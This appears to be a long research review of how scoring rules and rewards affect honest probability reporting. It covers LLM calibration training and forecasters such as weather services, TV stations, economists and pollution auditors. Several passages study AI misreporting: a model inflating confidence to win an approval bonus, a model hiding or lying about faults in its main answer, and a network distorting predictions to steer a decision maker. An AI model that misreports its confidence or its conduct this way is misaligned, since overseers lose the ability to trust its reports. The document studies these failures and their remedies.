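If the reward depended only on the confidence, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The combined reward removes this incentive, because an answer with a probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p² when the model reports p as its confidence. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct therefore earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the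 first answer would average about −0.07, so the deliberately wrong one would earn more.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, do use the logarithmic score, but they avoid this problem by training only the model's confidence. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and then rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10. Giving worse answers cannot raise the reward, because the reward affects only how the model rates answers it has already given.

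*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct method. A language model assigns a probability to every word or number it might write next, including each confidence level from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error each level would produce, weights it by the model's probability of writing that level, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The total is lowest when the model always writes the level closest to its chance of being correct.

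The table shows calibration error before and after training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The figures for *Rewarding Doubt* come from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which applied the *Rewarding Doubt* method to a model that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning.

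| Method and model | Trained kind of task, before | After | New kinds of task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5 7B, reading questions | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B, reading questions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
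| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5 7B, reading questions | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| *ConfTuner*, Ministral 8B, reading questions | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The studies used different tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Calibration improved in every row, but usually by less on new kinds of task.

### What the reward added

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the standard method of rewarding only correct answers. On the reading questions it was about as accurate as the model trained with the Brier score (63.0% against 62.1%), but its calibration error was 0.37. A model that got 63% of its answers right and gave 100% confidence every time would have the same error. The model was neither asked for its confidence during training nor scored on it, so this case is close to giving the score a weight of zero. Its overconfidence may have been sincere, since it had no evident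 incentive to exaggerate.

Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning. So the improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the prompt.

As Brier's rain example showed, calibrated reports can be uninformative. A model that gets 62% of its answers right and always reports 62% is calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.76. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.79 on the reading questions, which is only slightly better.

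They also looked at questions to which the model gave several different answers, at most one of which could be correct, so its confidence in those answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on the reading questions but often higher on new tasks. Incoherent reports can't all match a single set of coherent beliefs, so this test comes closer to measuring honesty than calibration does, although a coherent model can still misreport what it believes.

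### When the confidence barely varies

Wang and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning can leave reports so uninformative. They sampled confidence statements from three openly available models before any training on a score. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the models used the same few high values for right and wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports a model makes. Suppose a model reports a probability of either 0.95 or 0.6, and 0.6 would score better. If it reports each half of the time, training can easily compare them. If it reports 0.95 in 99% of cases, the initial push towards 0.6 is about 25 times weaker, because its size depends on how often the model produces each report.

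When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its calibration error fell, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted its confidence between a few values until the average was about right. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

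Their remedy is to train the model on the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They had it attempt each question 50 times, then replaced the confidence in each response with the average of the share of attempts that were right and that attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, a correct response got a confidence of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The model then learned from equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This lowered the final calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks.

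Moon came closer to training for honesty by fine-tuning OLMo 3 to output the belief proxy from the earlier experiments, the model's adjusted probability that its answer was correct. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% for almost every answer. Their Brier scores improved greatly because the original model had assigned near-certainty to its answers, most of which were wrong. But the trained versions resembled the forecaster in Brier's example who said 30% every day, and their reports distinguished right from wrong answers much less well than the proxy did. A Qwen model trained the same way used 14 different values and did better, so this failure may be specific to OLMo 3 or to the training settings.

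### Rewarding accuracy and approval together

The studies so far gave the models no reason to exaggerate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* reports an experiment that gave a model such a reason, but it selected among the model's responses instead of changing its parameters through training. Lovén and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B produce up to 32 responses to each of 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. A program then kept the response with the highest payoff, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for a report above an approval threshold.

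They used 540 configurations, covering every combination of six numbers of responses to choose from, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

Lovén and colleagues first tried asking the model for its confidence, but 93% of the selected responses gave 1.0 and the rest gave 0.95, which left almost no variation to select on. They instead used as the report a measure of how probable the words in a response were under the model. Choosing a higher report therefore meant choosing a response with more probable wording, so the study tested how a payoff shapes reports, and only indirectly whether a model reports what it believes.

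Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 responses raised the average Brier score from about 0.45 to 0.73. Much of this gain probably came from picking correct answers, since the program had data on which ones were correct. When the bonus was worth four times as much as a point of Brier score, the average fell to about 0.61.

The inflated reports also clustered just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. On tasks where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8. The share was 18.6% without selection and 19.2% when responses were chosen at random. Inflation increased with the size of the bonus until the bonus was worth about as much as a point of score, then levelled off.

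The program normally needed the true outcomes to calculate the score. Another version didn't check the answers and gave each response the score that its report would earn on average if the report were honest. Reports of 0 or 1 do best under that formula. A forecaster that calculates its score from its own confidence can therefore raise the score by reporting higher confidence, even if the scoring rule is proper. The selected reports averaged 0.96, but their actual Brier score was only 0.40.

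Lovén and colleagues repeated all 540 configurations with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. Their five predictions held for all three models: the bonus lowered the Brier score, larger bonuses inflated reports more, reports clustered just above the threshold, inflation was concentrated on hard tasks, and selection without a bonus improved the score. The evidence that larger bonuses inflated reports more was weaker in the two new models. The concentration of inflation on hard tasks is weak evidence about the bonus, because random selection produced the same pattern and the model was already overconfident on those tasks.

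The experiment never set the weight on the Brier score to zero. It also did not test whether training with such a payoff would have the same effect, which Lovén and colleagues leave as an open question.

### Rewarding a separate confession

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to add a confession after its main answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault. In situations unlike those it had trained on, the model often admitted faults that it had left out or lied about in its main answer, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

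The confession experiment gives the model's report a positive score weight and removes the side benefit of hiding a fault. It resembles the separate critic that Lovén and colleagues suggest, except that the same model does the work and reports on it. It measures honesty more directly than calibration studies because it compares what the model admits with what it did. But a confession describes conduct, so a model that admits to cheating on a task might still misstate a probability.

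The method depends on an evaluator that can recognise an honest confession, so Friedl and colleagues' objection applies: the model may learn to confess whatever the evaluator would notice. OpenAI's researchers assume that confessing is usually easier than inventing a story that fools the evaluator, and they found some support for this, especially for serious misbehaviour. The side benefit of hiding a fault could also return if a developer used confessions to reject answers and then trained the model to have more answers accepted.

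### After the scoring stops

A model's parameters stay fixed after training unless someone trains it again, so its calibration does not fade merely because nobody acts on the score. All the "after" figures in the table come from tests whose scores no longer changed the model, and they still show improved calibration. Calibration can get worse if the model is used in a situation unlike its training, or if later training rewards something else.

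The smaller improvements on new tasks are relevant to the first risk. The improvements in *ConfTuner* carried over well to some tasks and hardly at all to others. For Qwen2.5, the error on school mathematics was 0.13 before and after training. Li and colleagues also found that models trained to state percentages could express their confidence as high, medium or low, and that these labels separated right from wrong answers better than other methods' labels.

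Thresholds for answering are a stricter test because the rule can change after training. Moon describes *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), in which Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained models to abstain by penalising wrong answers. A single model given the size of the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model.

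Moon's own experiment trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The training examples told it to answer only when the adjusted belief proxy was above the threshold. Moon then tested it at those thresholds and at three new ones:

| Threshold | In training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

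A model that had learned the rule would have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. Another version, trained on four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It was also trained on more examples, so the wider range of thresholds may not be the only reason for the difference.

Moon added one line to the prompt that asked for a reply of a few words and didn't mention scores or how sure the model should be. With that line, both versions stopped being cautious. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions that the first version answered rose from 1% to at least 93%.

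The training also seems to have taught OLMo 3 more about which questions are hard in general than about which ones it could answer itself. Another copy that Moon trained on labels derived from a different model's knowledge chose which questions to answer about as well. With Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's, and the trained model did beat constant abstention at the unseen threshold of 0.75. Moon ran that test with only one training seed.

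These results suggest that a model whose answers change little with stated stakes may go on reporting as it did in training, even when told that nothing depends on the score. But if an unrelated instruction about length can undo a trained habit, the change from test questions to a public forecasting log might undo it too. None of these studies told a trained model that its score no longer mattered, and none continued training a calibrated model on approval alone, which would show how quickly such training erodes calibration.

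### Undoing a learned distortion

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studied the reverse case, in which a model has learned to distort its predictions and the incentive to do so then disappears. A small neural network predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Training scored only the prediction for the chosen action and let the network learn how its predictions affected the choice.

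Like the expert in *Decision Scoring Rules*, such a network scores better by steering the decision maker towards actions with more predictable outcomes. Suppose the decision maker wants an event to happen, and its probability is 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. An honest prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.75 for A and about 0.81 for B. If the network claims that the probability under A is only 0.2, the decision maker chooses B and the network's expected score is higher.

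Hudson's solution is to have two predictors compete, with each one's reward equal to its own score minus the other's. The decision maker uses the more favourable prediction for each action. If one predictor reports 0.2 for A and its rival honestly reports 0.5, the decision maker still chooses A. The first predictor's expected score is then 0.09 lower than its rival's. Steering the decision maker towards an action that is easier to predict also gains nothing, because it raises both scores.

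In the first experiment, networks trained without competition learned to distort their predictions. The predictions improved for the chosen actions but became less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker got worse results than with competition.

In the second experiment, Hudson started with a network that already distorted its predictions and tried three ways to correct it. The first removed the incentive to distort predictions, because training no longer took account of how they affected the choice. The second made the network compete against an identical copy of itself, which had much the same effect because it adjusts the network in nearly the same way. The third made two slightly different predictions from the same network compete. This reduced the distortion faster and further than removing the incentive did, and it led to better decisions. Hudson suggests that small disagreements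 help because the more accurate predictor gains when the decision maker chooses the action on which the predictions differ.

Hudson measured accuracy and decision quality in a toy setting, where the network had no beliefs separate from its predictions. Training also used the accuracy score throughout, so it kept correcting the predictions after the incentive to distort them was gone. If the score had been dropped at the same time, nothing in the training would have corrected the distortion.

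## Forecasters at work: who is checked and who is not

Some professional forecasters have had their forecasts checked regularly for decades, while others have kept no record of how theirs turned out. None of them is in the same position as an agent whose scores have no consequences, but their records show what happens when accuracy competes with attracting viewers, gaining publicity or advancing a career.

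### Rain forecasts from a public agency and a company

The US National Weather Service compares its published chances of rain with the weather that follows. In *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, two of its staff, Sangster and Manker (1987), called this checking especially important because of the feedback it provides. Feedback can make forecasters more skilful even if their pay doesn't depend on the results, so a good record would not show that the score had made anyone more honest.

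A commercial forecaster also has to please an audience. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website with the weather at 42 US locations between 2004 and 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. If its forecasters believed 5.5% and reported 20%, they worsened their expected Brier score by 0.021.

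Nate Silver, who writes about statistics, proposed a commercial motive in a magazine article that Curry (2012) quotes in *The weatherman is not a moron*. He argued that people blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind an unexpectedly dry day. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get the channel into trouble. Silver calls the bias deliberate in a passage from his book, which a reader copied into a comment on Econlib (2014).

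Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest a different cause. The channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and software then adjusted the numbers to fit. The software seems to have treated all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent because they all counted as dry. A forecaster could therefore have published a wrong number without choosing it.

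The channel's higher forecasts fit the software explanation better than a simple version of the commercial one. Suppose viewers mind a missed rainfall k times as much as a false alarm, and the channel minimises squared error with that weighting. Its best report for a true chance p is then

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Setting k to about 4.3 turns 5.5% into 20%, but it also turns 50% into 81%, and the channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The commercial motive could still explain the bias if viewers react mainly to whether the forecast warned them at all, because then only the low forecasts would need raising.

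Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) explain in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of precipitation because it thought people would read that as ignorance. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% but reports 60% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01.

The same study compared the channel with the Weather Service at 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table shows the average forecast and how often it rained.

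| Forecast | Weather Service forecast | Rain | Weather Channel forecast | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| One day ahead, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Three days ahead, October–March | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| Three days ahead, April–September | 15.8% | 21.9% | 19.2% | 21.8% |

The Weather Service was more skilful than the channel. One day ahead in the colder months, its squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of rain, while the channel's was 42% lower. The Weather Service had a shorter lead time in the western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the lead times matched.

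However, the Weather Service understated the chance of rain, and most of its probabilities failed the calibration test, which contradicts the passage in Silver's book praising its calibration. Part of the understatement arose because the agency's website usually left out chances below 20%, which Bickel and colleagues had to count as zero. The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain one day ahead, though by less than a percentage point in the warmer months, and understated it three to seven days ahead. The Weather Service, whose forecasts are checked, was more accurate, but its average forecast was not always closer to how often it rained.

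The Weather Service has also held back uncertainty to protect its credibility. In April 1997 it predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. Its past errors implied a 35% chance of water topping the levees, but it gave the public only the 49-foot figure. The river reached 54 feet and flooded the city. According to the article that Curry quotes, the forecasters later said they had feared the public would lose confidence if they mentioned any uncertainty. A Brier score could not have penalised this omission, because it is calculated only from the probabilities that a forecaster publishes.

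### Television stations that kept no score

Local television comes closer to forecasting without consequences. PRI's *Bad weather* (2008) describes the best-known comparison, which began as a school assignment. The fifth-grader Stefanie Eggleston and her father recorded evening forecasts from the Weather Service and the local stations in the Kansas City area for seven months. When a television forecaster gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

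No station kept records of its forecasts or compared them with the weather, according to an extract from the study posted on the blog Overcoming Bias. One station manager said presentation mattered more than accuracy in hiring. Dramatic forecasts, however, could make money. According to Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, news brings in 35–40% of a typical station's revenue, and weather accounts for about 30% of that, or roughly a ninth of the total. In MPR News' *CNN* (2016), meteorologist Chad Myers says local news directors often tell forecasters to hype storms.

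In the earlier model, such a forecaster has a score weight near zero and a side benefit from alarming reports, so the theory predicts exaggeration. The Kansas City figures are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. They cover one city for 220 days. The false certainties may have come from poor forecasting rather than a wish to attract viewers, and nobody asked the forecasters privately what they believed.

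Part of the study also used a poor measure, the share of correct calls. According to the extract McGinnis posted on a storm-chasing forum, the stations were right about rain roughly 85% of the time one day ahead and 73% of the time seven days ahead. A forecaster who always predicted dry weather would have been right 86.3% of the time. Counting correct calls rewards a forecaster for ignoring a real 30% chance of rain, whereas a proper score does not.

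On days when rain was possible, the Weather Service did worst when forecasting three or more days ahead. Sandford's *Why local TV weather forecasts really do suck* quotes its forecaster, who explained that it went above 50% only when it was sure of rain. If forecasters who believed the chance of rain was 70% followed that rule, they published a number they did not believe, even though their agency checked its forecasts. That would also help explain the low averages in the table.

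Some stations track their accuracy. Panovich (2015), a television forecaster, said that his station had kept records for ten years. A Kansas City station advertised that an outside company had rated its forecasts the most accurate for four years running (Scripps, *NBC Action Weather Plus Team Certified Kansas City's Most Accurate Forecast*). Accuracy records can therefore have consequences once a station finds that they attract viewers.

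Commercial forecasts can also understate the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months. The two media sources that published rain probabilities both set them too low. It rained on about 12% of the days they gave no chance of rain. In one source's seven-day-ahead forecasts, rain was slightly more common after a forecast of 0% than after a forecast of 20%.

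The Oklahoma City study also shows how easily a forecaster can advertise a good record. Two sources could each truthfully claim to be the most accurate at forecasting high temperatures four days ahead. One was most often within the correct five-degree band but had the largest average error, because its misses were bigger. Another had the smallest average error but was least often within the correct band.

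### Economists with names and analysts with careers

Forecasters who publish under their own names can gain from standing out. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined twenty years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey that prints the forecasters' names. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual's, yet many forecasters regularly made predictions far from it. The size of these deviations varied by the forecasters' industry, as one would expect if employers valued the publicity from an outlying forecast that proved correct.

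Comparing named and anonymous surveys gives some idea of how much reputation matters. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied a *Business Week* survey that named its forecasters. As they grew older and more established, they made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. Stark (1997) looked for the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which does not reveal who made which forecast, and did not find it. Stark suggested that this difference between the surveys could explain why the results differed.

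This fits the idea that named forecasters distort their reports to gain attention, but nobody assigned economists to the two surveys at random. Anonymity also removes both the publicity an economist could gain from a wild forecast and the reputation they could gain from an accurate one.

Hong and Kubik (2003) had better information about rewards in *Analyzing the Analysts*, which linked the earnings forecasts of thousands of stock analysts to their later jobs. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage. Among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than their peers were also more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell.

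These analysts were in the position of an agent with a positive score weight and a benefit that rises with the report. The theory predicts that they will forecast higher than they believe, and more so when optimism is better rewarded. But we can't tell from the job records whether an analyst is exaggerating or sincerely hopeful. If brokerages promote optimists, the most visible analysts will be optimistic even if they all report honestly.

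Analysts also revise their forecasts, and when they do, honesty can lower their total reward even under a proper score. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which each piece of evidence is either too high or too low by the same unknown amount. Anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the exact answer. An expert receives one piece on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public receives one on Monday. The rule pays the expert for improving on the latest public forecast.

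If the expert reveals Sunday's evidence, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday, which leaves the expert nothing to add. If the expert hides it, there is a 75% chance that the three pieces of evidence will include one of each kind, letting the expert announce the exact answer on Tuesday. Under most proper scoring rules, hiding the evidence earns a higher expected reward. Ban proposes shrinking the reward for later forecasts so that the expert loses more by waiting than they gain. This makes the expert report honestly and promptly under fairly mild conditions, but not in an extreme case like this one, where every error is the same size. An automated agent that updates its published forecasts could have the same incentive to withhold evidence, but only if its score counts.

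### When only the best score wins

Most forecasters whose scores matter compete for a rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that outside laboratories, organisers rarely pay people according to their proper scores. Organisers usually give a prize, a title or a job to whoever comes top.

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes it is 0.9, and whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 0.95 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The false report worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who scores better.

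Contestants do behave this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. That entry did not have to match his own estimate of each team's chances.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has only as many possible results as it has entrants, while each entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some lies must do as well as the truth. Their repair is a lottery. With n entrants and one event, each entrant wins with probability

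1/n + (own score − average score of the others) / n

In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 0.8 and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95. Honest reporting is now the best choice, whatever probability the rival reports.

However, the lottery gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest. One point of Brier score is worth the prize divided by the number of entrants. In a contest among 100 people for $1,000, a forecaster who misreports a probability by 0.1 loses 10 cents on average. The lottery also often picks the wrong winner, since even the best of 100 entrants has at most a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster.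 Honesty remains the best strategy if entrants believe the events are independent.

### Machines against people

By 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. In September they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that is open to people and machines and that no AI system had won before (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

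These results show that the systems can be accurate, but accuracy depends on knowledge as well as honesty. Suppose a system knows that half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half 10%, but reports 80% and 20%. Every report is false, yet its average Brier score is 0.90 (on the version where higher is better). An honest system that knows only that half of all events happen reports 50% every time and scores 0.75, so it ranks below the dishonest one.

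A ranking can also reward dishonesty, as in the example with one prize. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of forecasts exaggerated to win was more accurate than an average of honest ones. A team of systems could therefore do well partly because its members misreport. To measure honesty, an organiser would need a proxy for each system's belief, such as its forecast on the same question when no contest is mentioned.

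### Changing who pays the reporter

The weather and economic records don't isolate the effect of scoring. The Weather Service and a television station differ in whether anyone checks their forecasts, but also in skill, in what their audiences want and in the kind of person who takes the job. A station that hires for charm may end up with worse forecasters, who would make the same mistakes even if the station scored them. Forecasters who care about accuracy may also prefer to work where forecasts are checked.

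Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) avoided much of this problem with a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new auditing system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random share of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

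Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many false readings fell just below the limit, as the theory of thresholds predicts, because that was the smallest lie that would pass a plant. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that had failed. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so differences in skill or character between firms can't explain the result. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

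This experiment is the strongest evidence from working life that consequences change what people report. But the new system removed the auditors' incentive to please the client and added checks at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An auditor who had nothing to gain from the plant might have been honest without checks. The auditors were also reporting measurements, which another engineer could repeat, whereas nobody can check a forecaster's belief that way.

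### A public record that nobody uses

A published score could still put pressure on a forecaster if readers act on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied why some rules that require organisations to publish information about themselves work and others don't. In their account, such a rule works only if people notice the information, understand it and use it in their choices, and the organisation then notices that people are choosing differently and improves in response. One of their successful examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles display at the entrance, where customers see it as they decide whether to eat there.

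A public log of Brier scores could fail at any of these steps. Readers may never open it, may not know whether 0.84 is good, or may judge forecasters by something else. In a simulated tournament based on professional forecasts of American football, Naborn (2024) found that forecasters who had picked the winner of one game were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closest to the score. A reader who followed whoever picked the last winner would often choose the worse forecaster.

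Even buyers who believe better forecasts exist may not want them. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson describes trying to sell companies internal betting markets for predicting sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheaper and more accurate, but they usually weren't interested.

The last step, in which the forecaster responds, can also go wrong. If Silver is right about The Weather Channel, viewers noticed its errors and the channel responded, but because they complained more about missed rain than about false alarms, the channel exaggerated the chance of rain. Readers give forecasters the same incentive as a proper score only if they punish errors roughly as the score does.

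A scoring rule gives an automated agent no incentive if the agent gains nothing from its readers' trust and its developer never acts on its scores.
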